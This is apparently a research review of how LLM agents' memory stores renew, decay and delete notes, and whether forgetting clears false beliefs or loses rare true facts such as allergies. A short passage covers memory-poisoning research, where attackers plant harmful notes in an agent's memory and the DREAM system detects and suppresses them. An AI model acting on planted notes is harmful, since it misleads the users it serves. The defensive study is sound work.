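An agent can renew a note without using it. In the system of Edogun and colleagues, a search can return 20 facts for one question, and it renews them all, even those the agent doesn't use. How fast a fact fades depends on its type. Their fastest-fading type, for temporary states, leaves the working tier after four turns without a retrieval. Facts they call core anchors, such as who the user is, never fade, so fading can't remove a mistake about the user's identity. Exempting these facts still seems sensible, since a person's identity shouldn't expire just because nobody mentioned it.

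Like Oblivion, *MEMOIR* (2026) tries to renew only the notes that contributed to an answer. It estimates a note's contribution as the share of the note's words that appear in the answer. This estimate doesn't depend on whether the note is true, so a false note that the agent repeats word for word gets full credit. The paper acknowledges a feedback loop in which notes that the agent has already retrieved get more chances to earn credit. To counter this, the system gives a retrieval bonus to notes that the agent has rarely seen. The bonus could help the agent retrieve a rarely seen true note that contradicts an often retrieved false one, but the agent would still have to choose between them.

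Asadolahi and colleagues come closest to measuring this entrenchment. They report that when an agent retrieves memories by their stored scores, it reuses the most overvalued wrong memories most. This is nearly true by construction, because they give every wrong memory a true value of zero, so the most overvalued ones are those with the highest scores.

In their larger and more informative experiment, an agent wrote database queries for 1,534 questions. For each question, it read the four most similar past attempts and the grades it had given them, wrote a query, graded it without seeing the right answer, and stored the result. The agent failed on 32% of questions when none of the four past attempts was a wrong query it had graded as correct, and on 61% when all four were. It graded 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its right ones as correct.

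From these figures, a model with feedback predicts that 45% of the memories graded as correct will be wrong, and the observed share was 42%. Asadolahi and colleagues calculate that the share would be 28% without feedback, and conclude that errors compound through memory.

That conclusion is doubtful. The 28% assumes that an agent without feedback would fail on 32% of questions, but that rate comes from questions for which the agent found good precedents, and those were probably easier. Asadolahi and colleagues found the same pattern within each of three difficulty levels, but three levels control only coarsely for difficulty. They also ran the agent with no memory, and it failed on 47.6% of questions, slightly more than the 46% with memory. With the same grader, 43% of the no-memory agent's answers marked correct would have been wrong, which is about what they observed with memory.

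There is better evidence that trusting wrong memories does some harm. When the system lowered the grades of queries that crashed, returned nothing or showed other signs of error, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%, averaged over two runs. But this agent kept every memory, so the experiment can't show how renewal and decay interact. A direct test would give two agents the same false notes and decay rule, let reading renew the notes of only one agent, and count the false notes each had left.

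Feedback from use need not entrench errors if failures count against a memory. *When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) proposes scoring each memory by the share of tasks that succeeded when the agent retrieved it. In simulations where the agent favoured high-scoring memories, it did not end up relying on bad ones. Simsek notes that MemoryBank's forgetting curve ignores outcomes. However, the shop's false rule would score well here too, because the Thursday orders succeed. Counting failures catches false beliefs that make tasks fail, but misses those that only make the agent avoid something that would have worked.

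### A derived note has its own clock

When an agent writes a note, the software normally records the current date and gives the note full strength, even if the note is derived from an earlier one and only restates an old belief. A belief can therefore last longer than any single note that contains it. If notes have a lifetime of 10 days, a note derived from the original on day 9 lasts until day 19, and a third note derived from that one on day 18 lasts until day 28.

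A derived note always outlives its source if both have the same fixed lifetime, because the agent wrote it later. In the model above, a false note that the agent reads five times over a 10-day lifetime has a 41% chance of leaving at least one derived note behind. With 30 readings over 60 days, the chance is 96%.

Renewal can widen the gap, because an agent may read a general note more often than the specific note it came from. Suppose the shop's agent derives "supplier B is unreliable" from the Friday note a day after writing it. If the agent needs the Friday note only on Fridays, the MemoryBank rule with a 0.1 threshold deletes that note within the week. If it reads the general note every day to choose a supplier, that note is never deleted. The shop then keeps the vague note but loses the one that someone could have checked against the order history.

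Rewriting can have a similar effect. In the example from *KEEPER*, the false claim about the pot survived several rewrites of the agent's memory. If a system dated that memory by its last rewrite, the claim would have looked new after each one.

To analyze faulty rules, Wang and colleagues record which stored rules were in the agent's context during each task, and they keep this record after a rule is gone. A memory system could use such a record to count a derived note's age from the date of its oldest source. But the record includes every rule the agent saw, whether or not it influenced the agent, so many notes that did not depend on the old rule would also fade sooner. Some conclusions drawn from old notes are also true and worth keeping.

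### Why forgetting works in fading-memory filters

Deliberate forgetting works well in Kalman filters, where engineers have long used it to limit the effect of errors. These algorithms estimate something hidden, such as an aircraft's position, by combining a model's predictions with noisy measurements. If the model is slightly wrong and the filter gives full weight to all past data, the filter underestimates the error in its estimate. It then gives new measurements too little weight to correct the estimate, and the model's errors accumulate.

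A fading-memory filter avoids this by discounting old data at every step. *The Extended Kalman Filter is a Natural Gradient Descent in Trajectory Space* (2019) describes a version that multiplies the weight of earlier observations by 1/(1 + α) at each step, where α sets the speed of forgetting. According to *Recursive Bayesian Filters for Data Assimilation* (2009), the discount makes a filter more robust to bad past information, such as a wrong starting value or an occasional wild measurement. A wrong starting value is much like a note that was false when it was written.

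*Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023) gives the equations for a closely related method. When there is only one number x to estimate, and each measurement y is a direct reading of it, they reduce to

I_new = λ × I_old + 1

x_new = x_old + (y − x_old) / I_new

Here I is the weight behind the current estimate, counted in measurements. λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much old weight remains after each step, so nothing fades if λ is 1.

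Suppose supplier B delivers in 3 days, but the shop's estimate is 9 days, weighted as ten deliveries. Without forgetting, ten real deliveries bring the estimate down to 6.0 days and thirty bring it to 4.5. With λ at 0.9, the old error shrinks by a tenth with every delivery, so the estimate is 5.1 days after ten deliveries and 3.3 after thirty.

Forgetting makes the estimate easier to correct, but only new deliveries correct it. If none arrive, λ still reduces the weight behind the estimate, which stays at 9 days. After ten steps without a delivery, the wrong estimate has the weight of only 3.5 deliveries, so the next delivery moves it by about 1.4 days instead of 0.6.

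Now suppose the shop has no new deliveries, and each day the system enters its own estimate as if it were a measurement. Then y equals x_old, so the estimate stays at 9 days. But each entry adds 1 to the weight, which exactly replaces what λ removes, so the shop stays as confident in the wrong figure as it was at the start. Renewal on recall preserves a false note in much the same way, because it treats each reading of the note as a reason to keep it.

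The agent's beliefs also affect which measurements it gets. An aircraft's instruments keep measuring its position whatever the filter estimates, but the shop's agent, because of the Friday note, doesn't place the orders that would show the note is wrong. Deleting the note can let those orders resume, a benefit with no close counterpart in the filter.

Some parts of an agent do resemble a filter. The system of Wang and colleagues chooses among four ways of using past records, according to how well each has worked on similar tasks. Every new training task adds a result, and each step multiplies the weight of older results by 0.998. In a simulation of household tasks, the agent succeeded 96.0% of the time with this setting and 88.7% without fading. Faster fading also did worse than 0.998, with 87.3% at 0.990 and 90.0% at 0.980. The uneven pattern and only three runs per setting suggest a good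 deal of noise, so this is only weak evidence that slow fading helps.

A memory store could be more like a filter if only outside evidence renewed a note. Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, proposes something close to this. In Gu's example, a programming agent has a note about which file contains a certain piece of code. When someone reorganises the code, the note becomes wrong but still ranks highly, because it matches the subject and the agent has used it often. Gu would lower a note's rank the longer it goes unverified, and have the agent check the note against the actual files before relying on it. In the shop, reading the Friday note or placing a successful Thursday order would then do nothing to preserve the note, because only an attempt to order on a Friday would test it.

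## Experiments on whether errors fade from memory

The cleanest test of whether decay clears false beliefs would be to put the same false notes into two copies of an agent, let notes fade in only one, and count how often each copy still acted on the false notes. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Three studies come fairly close. Together they give good evidence on how errors last, but in each one something other than decay can explain most of the result.

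### One error, followed for twelve turns

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, traced what happened to single planted errors. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns each between a simulated user and a model with long-term memory. Each conversation had one target fact about the user, such as a preference, plan or routine. At turn 3, they replaced the model's answer with one that contained a false statement about that fact, then followed the statement for the remaining 12 turns. For comparison, they used a matched answer that differed only in giving the true statement.

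A false answer can affect later answers if the system writes it into memory or the user builds on it in the next question. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran each conversation four times, so that the false answer reached the memory, the simulated user, both or neither, and then let the runs continue on their own. They measured the effect of an error as how much more often it appeared in a run that received it than in the run where it reached neither.

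The error faded fast in ordinary answers. In runs where it reached both the memory and the user, the small model Qwen2.5-7B initially stated the false claim or relied on it much more often than in the clean run, with a difference of 58.4 percentage points one turn after the mistake and 4.0 points after 12 turns. For OLMo3-7B, another small model, the difference fell from 64.2 to 6.7 points over the same period.

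Part of that drop probably has nothing to do with memory. Conversations change topic, and an answer about dinner gives the model no occasion to repeat a mistake about a train. So Xiao and colleagues also asked a fixed question about the fact itself at every distance from the mistake. One turn later, Qwen repeated the error in response to this question 94.4 points more often than in the clean run, and OLMo 76.7 points more often. This effect also shrank, but it lasted longer than the effect on ordinary answers. Some errors that no longer appeared in the conversation were therefore still in memory, or came back when someone asked about the fact.

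The probabilities that the models assigned to a false and a true answer measure an error's effect more finely than the answers alone. One turn after the mistake, the error had raised the per-token probability of the false answer relative to the true one by a factor of about 6.6 in Qwen and about 3.1 in OLMo. This preference also weakened gradually, and it could remain after the model had stopped giving the false answer. A user who watched only the answers could therefore conclude too early that the error was gone.

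Errors that entered through memory generally had larger and longer-lasting effects than errors that entered through the user's next question. Errors about preferences lasted longest with Qwen, and errors about plans lasted longest with OLMo. Protecting a user's preferences from fading, which a designer might reasonably do, would therefore also protect the errors that last longest with Qwen.

Xiao and colleagues kept only conversations in which the false statement had entered the memory, 125 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo. Their figures therefore describe what happens to an error after the system stores it, but don't measure how often a system stores one. A larger Qwen model judged whether each text contained the error. A different model, GLM-5.2, judged all 35,280 cases again and found fewer errors, but the curves over time had nearly the same shape.

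### Was it decay?

In the main experiment, Xiao and colleagues used what they call a MemoryBank-style store, and the error's presence in it fell steadily over the 12 turns. They also tested a store that keeps every turn as a separate note and retrieves the three notes that share the most words with the current question. The error mostly persisted in that store.

This result probably doesn't show that decay helps, even though MemoryBank is the system with the forgetting curve. Xiao and colleagues mention MemoryBank's forgetting when they review earlier work, but they describe no retention formula, memory strength or recall count for their own store. A model updates that store after every turn, writing at most 256 tokens (roughly 190 words).

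If each update replaces the whole memory, as the description suggests, the model has to fit a growing conversation into the same space. By the last turn, it has to compress up to about 3,000 tokens of questions and answers into 256. It can easily drop a detail from turn 3 in the process, whether that detail is true or false. This overwriting could also happen in a system without any decay rule.

Even with a real MemoryBank curve, retention would hardly have fallen during these conversations. If time is measured in days, a new note's retention is still 0.96 after an hour.

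The result for separate notes is nearly true by definition, since a store that never deletes an entry will still contain it 12 turns later. The software used recency only to break ties in retrieval. Xiao and colleagues compare the two stores only on what the memory contained. A more interesting comparison would be whether the agent with separate notes also repeated the error more often in its answers.

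The rewriting model may sometimes have detected the mistake and corrected it. The measurements can't distinguish this from simple loss, because they count a memory as free of the error whether it omits the false claim or records that the claim was wrong. The difference matters a great deal to a shop that wants to avoid blaming supplier B again.

### Undoing the error by hand

Xiao and colleagues also tested what it takes to deliberately remove an error's influence. Using Qwen and the MemoryBank-style store, they let the error spread for a few turns. Just before turn 6, they replaced the memory, the conversation history or both with the version from the clean run. They then asked direct questions about the fact for the rest of the conversation. The remaining effect in the table is the average difference from the clean run in how often the answers repeated the error.

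| What they restored | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.178 | – |
| Conversation history only | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

Restoring both puts the agent almost exactly where it would have been without the mistake, so the 98.3% is unsurprising. The 70.2% is more informative, because it shows that even with a perfect memory, the agent kept nearly a third of the error's effect due to the mistake still being in its current conversation.

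In the middle of a conversation, decay would probably work less well than this repair, because it affects only the memory and leaves a gap where the repair restored the true statement. Memory matters much more once the conversation is over and its text has left the context window. Removing the false note could then be enough, provided that the agent hasn't drawn any conclusions from it.

### Agents that copy their own past work

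Conversations of 15 turns are short, and one planted error is little false information for an agent to handle. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, followed agents through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, during which the agents' memories could fill up with their own mistakes.

The experiments used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions from hospital records. AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds. CIC-IoT Agent identifies the type of attack from network traffic. Each agent stores past tasks with its outputs, and for a new task it retrieves the most similar ones as examples. EHRAgent retrieves four, CIC-IoT Agent three and AgentDriver one.

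Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. They call this experience-following. It appeared in all three agents, and also when AgentDriver ran on two larger models. It is useful when the old output was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tends to copy the mistake and store the result, so the error spreads.

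To measure the damage, they gave AgentDriver the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored paths with the correct ones. The agent did better immediately. Without the corrections, AgentDriver fell further behind the corrected version over the run, both when it stored everything it produced and when a language model chose what to store. When it stored only paths close to the correct one, it caught up and was slightly ahead after about 2,000 tasks.

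What an agent stores can therefore greatly affect its accuracy. With a fixed set of 100 examples, EHRAgent answered 16.89% of questions correctly. Storing everything lowered this to 13.04%, and storing only confirmed answers raised it to 38.86%. The corresponding figures for CIC-IoT Agent differed much less, at 60.25%, 60.00% and 63.33%.

These wrong outputs are notes that were false from the start, the hard case for decay.

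### Deleting notes by disuse and by usefulness

Xiong and colleagues compared two ways of deleting notes. One, deletion by disuse, removes notes that the agent has rarely or never retrieved during a recent period. EHRAgent deleted notes it had not retrieved in 200 tasks, and the other two agents deleted notes they had retrieved at most once in 300. They chose this method as a simpler version of forgetting rules like MemoryBank's. It uses a sharp cutoff instead of MemoryBank's curve, but under both rules a note stays if the agent keeps retrieving it.

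Deletion by usefulness removes a note if, after the agent has used it about five times, the average result of those tasks is too poor. This is not decay, because it depends on results.

Deciding whether to store a note and judging later tasks both require an evaluator. The strict evaluator compares the agent's output with the right answer, standing in for a careful human. The coarse evaluator uses a language model's opinion, which for EHRAgent is just the model's own signal that it has finished the task. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of notes in brackets.

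| Evaluator and deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, no deletion | 38.89% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |
| Strict, disuse | 39.04% (302) | 50.94% (467) | 61.83% (148) |
| Strict, usefulness | 42.65% (784) | 51.81% (846) | 67.67% (755) |
| Strict, both rules | 42.88% (248) | 49.81% (323) | 63.50% (82) |
| Coarse, no deletion | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.04% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
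| Coarse, disuse | 30.30% (379) | 36.39% (426) | 59.58% (163) |
| Coarse, usefulness | 32.04% (1,818) | 34.02% (1,019) | 53.08% (1,115) |
| Coarse, both rules | 29.52% (377) | 35.63% (372) | 53.83% (160) |

With the strict evaluator, deleting notes for disuse removed 70% of EHRAgent's notes and left its accuracy almost unchanged, with about four more correct answers out of 2,392 questions. When notes were deleted based on usefulness instead, the agent answered about 90 more questions correctly.

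Removing false beliefs probably explains little of that gain, because the strict evaluator had already kept almost all wrong answers out of the store. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gain instead to removing notes that are correct but make poor examples, because the new task looks similar but needs a different answer. They call this problem misaligned experience replay. The notes that the usefulness rule deleted from EHRAgent fit this description, since they matched new questions well but led to quite different outputs.

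The ranking changes with the coarse evaluator. Deletion by usefulness goes from clearly best to clearly worst for CIC-IoT Agent, where it lowers the score by 7.6 points, and it also does worst for AgentDriver. Only EHRAgent still gains slightly. Deleting notes for leading to bad results can't work well if the evaluator can't reliably identify those results. In CIC-IoT Agent, the store ended up larger than without deletion although the agent was right less often, so the evaluator was probably accepting more wrong answers.

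Deleting memories for disuse doesn't require an evaluator, and the results hardly depend on which evaluator the agent has. With the coarse evaluator, each agent's score fell by about one point or less. This rule is therefore the safer of the two when nobody can check the results.

### How many of the deleted notes were false?

Xiong and colleagues don't report how many false notes each rule removed, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how many there were. With the coarse evaluator and no deletion, EHRAgent answered 31.35% of 2,392 questions correctly, or about 750. It added 1,781 notes to its initial 100, so at least 1,031 of the new notes, more than half the store, must have been wrong.

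Deleting notes for disuse removed about 80% of that store, and accuracy fell from 31.35% to 30.30%. If the rule had removed mainly false notes, the agent would have had better examples to copy and should have improved. The small drop is more consistent with the rule removing true and false notes at similar rates, which is expected if a note's use depends on its subject. The agent also still read four notes per question, so the next-best match replaced each deleted one.

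This is the study's most direct evidence on decay and false beliefs, though still indirect, and it is unfavourable. The one-point difference could be chance, and the rule may have removed some harmful notes along with some valuable ones.

The agents that stored everything would have been a harder test, because by the same arithmetic at least 83% of EHRAgent's store was wrong in that condition. But Xiong and colleagues tried deletion only together with selective storage, so nobody knows what deleting unused memories would have done where errors were most common. It might have helped, since the initial 100 correct examples were competing with about 2,000 wrong ones, but it might equally have deleted the correct ones.

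The conference version of the paper has somewhat different numbers. Ida (2026), in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a set of slides for a Japanese research seminar, reproduces the revised results for the strict evaluator:

| Deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent | RegAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.67% | 51.00% | 85.40% | 70.95% |
| Disuse | 38.59% | 50.94% | 80.80% | 67.65% |
| Usefulness | 42.06% | 51.81% | 89.60% | 69.80% |
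| Both rules | 42.34% | 49.97% | 85.50% | 66.58% |

RegAgent is a new, artificial agent that predicts the output of a hidden formula, so the researchers can compute exactly how wrong each note is. Deleting notes for disuse now lowers the scores of all four agents, though two of them lose less than a tenth of a point. EHRAgent's earlier tiny gain is now a tiny loss. CIC-IoT Agent scores far higher than before under every rule, but deleting for disuse lowers its score by 4.6 points, which is too much to consider harmless. Deleting by usefulness gives higher scores than deleting for disuse for all four agents, but RegAgent scored best when nothing was deleted.

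In this version, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the results of later tasks as free quality labels for the notes the agent used in them. The labels are free only if the agent finds out how its tasks went. They also share a weakness with Simsek's success scores, since both would favour the shop's false rule about Fridays.

### When the work changes

The case for deleting unused notes is stronger when an agent moves on to different work. Xiong and colleagues sorted the tasks of EHRAgent and AgentDriver into three groups by similarity and presented one group after another. When a new group began, notes from the earlier one became less relevant all at once.

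Overall, the agents performed about as well as they had without the sorting. For EHRAgent, using both rules worked better than deletion by usefulness alone. The two had scored almost the same on unsorted tasks (42.88% and 42.65%), so deletion by disuse was plausibly helping to clear out notes about old tasks. Xiong and colleagues draw this conclusion too, although they didn't test deletion by disuse on its own here. For AgentDriver, an agent that deleted nothing beat the score that both rules together had reached on unsorted tasks.

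The notes from earlier groups were still true, but they were about something else. The result supports using decay to keep a memory relevant, which is close to what its designers wanted.

### Keeping the records and throwing away the rules

The agents in Xiong and colleagues' experiments reuse old outputs directly. Agents that also write general rules can reproduce errors in the way Wang and colleagues describe, by relearning a deleted rule from records of what they did while following it.

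They note in a short formal remark that when a maintenance step deletes some notes, any other notes descended from a faulty rule, over any number of generations, stay in the store. The records of past tasks are also unchanged. Deleting only the original rule therefore leaves all of its descendants in the store.

This is a point about record-keeping and would be hard to dispute. It means that each derived rule has to decay separately, and that the records remain even after all the rules have decayed.

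Their own design, Anti-Persistence, stores no inferred rules at all. For each new task, the system retrieves up to five records and uses them in one of the four ways it chooses among:

- It gives the agent the records as they are.
- It extracts patterns of action from successful tasks.
- It writes a broader strategy based on successful tasks.
- It writes warnings based on failed tasks, with one success for contrast if there is one.

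The agent does the task with this guidance, and the system then stores the record and the outcome but discards the guidance. In the offspring model's terms, a rule lasts for exactly one task, so the agent can't read it again, while the records are kept forever.

In the shop example, the failed Friday order would stay in memory. For each Friday task, the system could still infer from it that supplier B doesn't ship on Fridays. But it would start each time from the record of that order and any later orders it retrieved, and it would never have "supplier B is unreliable" as a separate note to build on.

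### How much the discarded rules mattered

Wang and colleagues tested their design on household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), shopping tasks (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). The agents went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, they attempted a separate set of test tasks with their memory frozen.

The most relevant comparison is between two versions of Anti-Persistence that both wrote guidance for the current task. One discarded the guidance afterwards, and the other stored it for later tasks. The table shows the share of test tasks each version solved at the end, averaged over three runs.

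| Model and tasks | Rules discarded | Rules kept | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% | 28.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% | 6.7 |

The largest difference was for Llama on ALFWorld. Without any memory, it solved 29.3% of the tasks, so it did no better with kept rules than with no memory. Qwen, which is much better at these tasks, lost far less from keeping rules. Perhaps a stronger model writes better rules, or more often ignores a bad one.

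The same pattern appears in the main results, across three models and three sets of tasks. Anti-Persistence solved 59.9% of test tasks on average. An agent that kept only records solved 53.5%, one that kept only rules 49.0%, and one that kept both 49.3%.

Removing stored rules clearly helped these agents, but it is less clear that it helped by removing false ones. A kept rule can do harm because it is wrong, because it is right but doesn't suit the task, or because it takes up room a more useful text could use. Wang and colleagues didn't check which of the kept rules were wrong.

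One of their smaller experiments suggests that false rules are only part of the problem. They had GPT-5.5 review each new rule before the agent stored it. For an agent that kept only rules, the review raised success on WebShop from 38.7% to 46.0%, so it presumably caught some bad rules. But when they added the approved rules to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. These are single figures without error margins, but it is hard to explain a 12-point loss by errors alone if a strong model had approved every rule.

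They also looked for direct signs that errors reproduce. They flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least five points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often than rules without one. The largest gap was 55 points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

That fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. A rule could be flagged after only three retrievals, and an agent might retrieve certain rules mainly on difficult tasks. A family of rules about a difficult kind of task would then collect flags even if every rule in it were sound. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem of task difficulty and don't treat the result as proof of causation.

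Selective pruning worked less well than discarding everything. Wang and colleagues adapted an earlier system, AutoRefine, which scores each rule by its success rate and gives a bonus for frequent use. Every two rounds, it deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the rules that the agent has used at least three times. The adapted system scored higher than keeping all rules in two of nine settings, the same in one and lower in six. AutoRefine also finds and writes rules differently, so the lower scores may not be due to pruning.

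None of these comparisons tests decay, because no rule fades with age. Each rule lasts either for one task or for the rest of the run, unless pruning removes it for poor results. A more informative test would have kept rules for, say, 50 tasks and checked whether the agent did nearly as well as when it discarded them after each task. A short lifetime should capture much of the benefit of discarding rules if they mostly do harm after many reuses, but not if they do harm from the first reuse.

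### The recency test

Anti-Persistence has a fading rule that discounts older results when the system chooses among its four methods. The task records do not fade, and the system retrieves them regardless of age. Wang and colleagues reason that an old result may be a poor guide to which method works best now, even if the task record is still a good example.

The advantage of slow fading on household tasks also appeared on WebShop. The agent solved 54.0% of the tasks with the default factor of 0.998 and 48.7% when nothing faded. With faster fading, it solved 44.7% at 0.990 and 48.7% at 0.980. At the default setting, a result still has 37% of its original weight after 500 training tasks, the length of the whole run. Even taken at face value, these uneven results support only a very gentle discount on feedback and give no reason to delete old notes.

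### Tests with planted false notes

Wang and colleagues planted false rules in one experiment, which used 30 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of rules with the same scope, one correct and one incorrect. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% of the tasks with no rules, 40% with the correct rules and 20% with the incorrect ones.

The gap between 23% and 20% is about one task, so the false rules did little measurable harm compared with having no rules, but a lot compared with having the correct ones. This suggests that deleting a false rule would help the agent little unless it then learned the correct one. Thirty tasks are too few to be confident about that, and some false notes surely do more damage, as the outdated statements did in Poikarayil and colleagues' experiment. The rules also stayed fixed, so the experiment can't show whether the errors would have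 faded or spread.

Research on memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful notes, comes closer to combining false notes with forgetting. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents DREAM, a system that suppresses planted notes. It cut the success rate of one class of attacks by more than 95% while the agent stayed useful for normal work. DREAM first disturbs the memory slightly and looks for notes that react abnormally. It then weakens the notes it flags as harmful and strengthens the others. A decay rule has no such test, and an honest mistake like the Friday note might not react abnormally.

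*Novel Memory Forgetting Techniques for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) includes a table of false-memory rates from earlier studies of different systems, one of which had a rate of 6.8%. Because the systems differ in other ways, the table can't show the effect of a forgetting rule alone.

*Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. It describes a memory that arranges an agent's notes in branches and gives each a retention score. The evaluation uses 100 long scenarios with 1,118 notes, 409 of them deliberately poisoned. Five versions of the memory receive the same notes, so any difference in how far the poison spreads must come from how each version handles the notes.

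One of these versions still computes the retention scores but doesn't use them to suppress low-scoring notes, fold up old branches or reopen folded ones. Because all three functions are switched off together, comparing this version with the full system can't isolate the effect of suppression. A sixth version that switched off only suppression would come close to a real test of decay, provided the score depended only on a note's age and use.

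## True information lost to decay

Decay is most dangerous to facts that an agent seldom encounters or needs, and some of these matter a great deal. A user may mention an allergy once and ask about medicines a year later. A tax deadline comes once a year, and the shop needs supplier C's rule about tax numbers only twice a year. Hu and colleagues warn that overly aggressive pruning can erase such rare but essential knowledge.

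Suppose the agent observes a fact w times a day on average and makes a note of it, and the note lasts L days however often the agent reads it. Once the note is gone, it takes 1/w days on average before the agent observes the fact again. The note is therefore available for

L / (L + 1/w) = wL / (1 + wL)

of the time. The table gives this share for some invented lifetimes and frequencies.

| Lifetime of a note | Fact observed every 5 days (w = 0.2) | Every 100 days (w = 0.01) | Once a year |
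|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 67% | 9% | 3% |
| 20 days | 80% | 17% | 5% |
| 60 days | 92% | 38% | 14% |
| 365 days | 99% | 78% | 50% |

In the earlier model of spreading errors, a line of false notes could keep growing if notes lasted more than 20 days. But if notes last 20 days and the agent observes a fact every 100 days, it lacks that fact 83% of the time. To have the fact 90% of the time, its notes would have to last 900 days.

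The formula assumes that the agent ignores new observations of a fact it already has a note about. If each new observation instead restarts the note's lifetime, and observations come at random, the share is 1 − e^(−wL). With a 10-day lifetime, this raises the share from 67% to 86% for the common fact, but only from 9% to 10% for the fact observed every 100 days.

For a yearly deadline, even 3% is too high. The agent probably learns of the deadline around the date itself and next needs the note shortly before the following year's deadline, when the note has been gone for most of a year. Renewing notes on recall doesn't help, because the agent has no reason to read this one in between. Neither a note's age nor its use indicates how much harm losing it would do.

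### An allergy mentioned in passing

*Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of fact in a different sort of memory, the KV cache, which stores the numbers a model computes while reading a conversation so that it doesn't have to process the text again. The cache grows with every turn. For an assistant on a phone, it can take up more space than the model itself within a month, so the software has to delete parts of it. The cache contains no written notes, but deleting from it raises the same difficulty as decay, because the software has to choose what to delete before the user asks the question that needs it.

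Zhu and colleagues built 100 conversations of 30 rounds each. The user made everyday requests and mentioned two important facts in passing, such as a drug allergy, a medication or an emergency contact. Answering the question at the end required recalling the fact. With the full cache, the model Qwen2.5-7B recalled 97% of the facts. With the cache cut to 20% of its size, it recalled 0% or 1% under each of five deletion rules. Two of these rules keep mainly recent or recently used text, so they closely resemble decay.

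The most promising rule ranked each piece of text by how much attention it received from the model over the whole conversation. It placed the important facts between 16th and 59th out of about 161 pieces, above most of the conversation. But the opening and the latest turns had reserved places, leaving room for only about seven other pieces. Recall was high only when the software kept most of the cache, rising from 43% with 40% kept to 80% with 60% kept and 96.5% with 80% kept.

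Recall looked much better in earlier tests because the software had access to the final question when it chose what to delete. The two best rules recalled 83% and 87% of the facts. Real assistants and decay rules don't have access to future questions.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a simple note store. They asked the same model to extract lasting facts from the conversation, then gave it those notes along with the question. It recalled 51% of the facts, far more than with the shortened cache. But this means that about half of the facts never became notes, and any loss through decay would be in addition to that.

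### What it costs to delete a current fact

*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) measured more directly what an agent gains from losing outdated facts and what it loses when a current fact is lost too. The test has 530 questions about things that can change, such as where a person lives. Each question comes with about ten stored statements, some of them irrelevant, and each statement has a correct label such as "current", "superseded" or "expired". The software can give the model every statement without labels, delete the statements labelled superseded or expired, or keep every statement and show the labels.

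With perfect labels, deletion raised accuracy for all three models tested, from 60.0% to 77.5% for GPT-4o-mini, from 55.8% to 76.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 58.3% to 81.7% for a larger Claude Sonnet model. The deletion itself caused the gains, since the same headings and layout without any deletion made almost no difference.

For 204 of the questions, Vinayaka then replaced a growing share of the labels with random wrong ones. With perfect labels, deletion raised accuracy on these questions by 18.6 to 23.0 percentage points, depending on the model. When each label had a 50% chance of being replaced, the lowest reliability tested, deletion lowered accuracy by 17.6 to 18.1 points. The table shows a second run with GPT-4o-mini, which used new random errors and also tested keeping every statement with its label. Changes are in percentage points, compared with giving the model every statement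 unlabelled.

| Labels that were correct | Questions for which a needed current fact was deleted | Change from deleting | Change from showing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +18.1 | +15.7 |
| 89% | 5% | +10.8 | +9.3 |
| 83% | 9% | +7.4 | +5.4 |
| 74% | 17% | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| 61% | 26% | −9.8 | −11.8 |
| 55% | 28% | −12.3 | −11.8 |

Deletion stopped helping when it removed a needed fact for about 18% of questions, a threshold estimated by interpolation. At the lowest reliability, deletion lowered the score by 12.3 points, compared with 18.1 for the same model in the first run, so the size of the loss depends a good deal on which labels are wrong.

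Wrong labels caused errors even when every statement was kept. The current fact was always available, but the model sometimes followed a label that marked it as outdated. Showing no labels worked better than showing unreliable ones.

A test with Haiku on 150 questions measured the effects of the two kinds of error separately. One version introduced only false drops, which remove current facts, and the other only false keeps, which retain outdated ones. At an error rate of 20%, filtering gained 18.0 points with false keeps but only 4.7 with false drops. At 40%, it gained 10.7 points with false keeps and lost 3.3 with false drops. Both differences, 13.3 and 14.0 points, are statistically significant.

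It makes sense that false drops do more harm here. After a false keep, the current fact is still in the model's context, and the model may use it instead of the outdated one. After a false drop, the answer is missing. The models were instructed to reply "UNKNOWN" in that case, and the grading treated this reply as a wrong answer, though a user might much prefer it to an old address.

The size of the asymmetry is less certain than its direction. If each wrongly dropped memory simply did more harm than each wrongly kept one, the gap should roughly double when the error rate doubles, but it hardly grew. With 150 questions, the lack of growth could well be noise.

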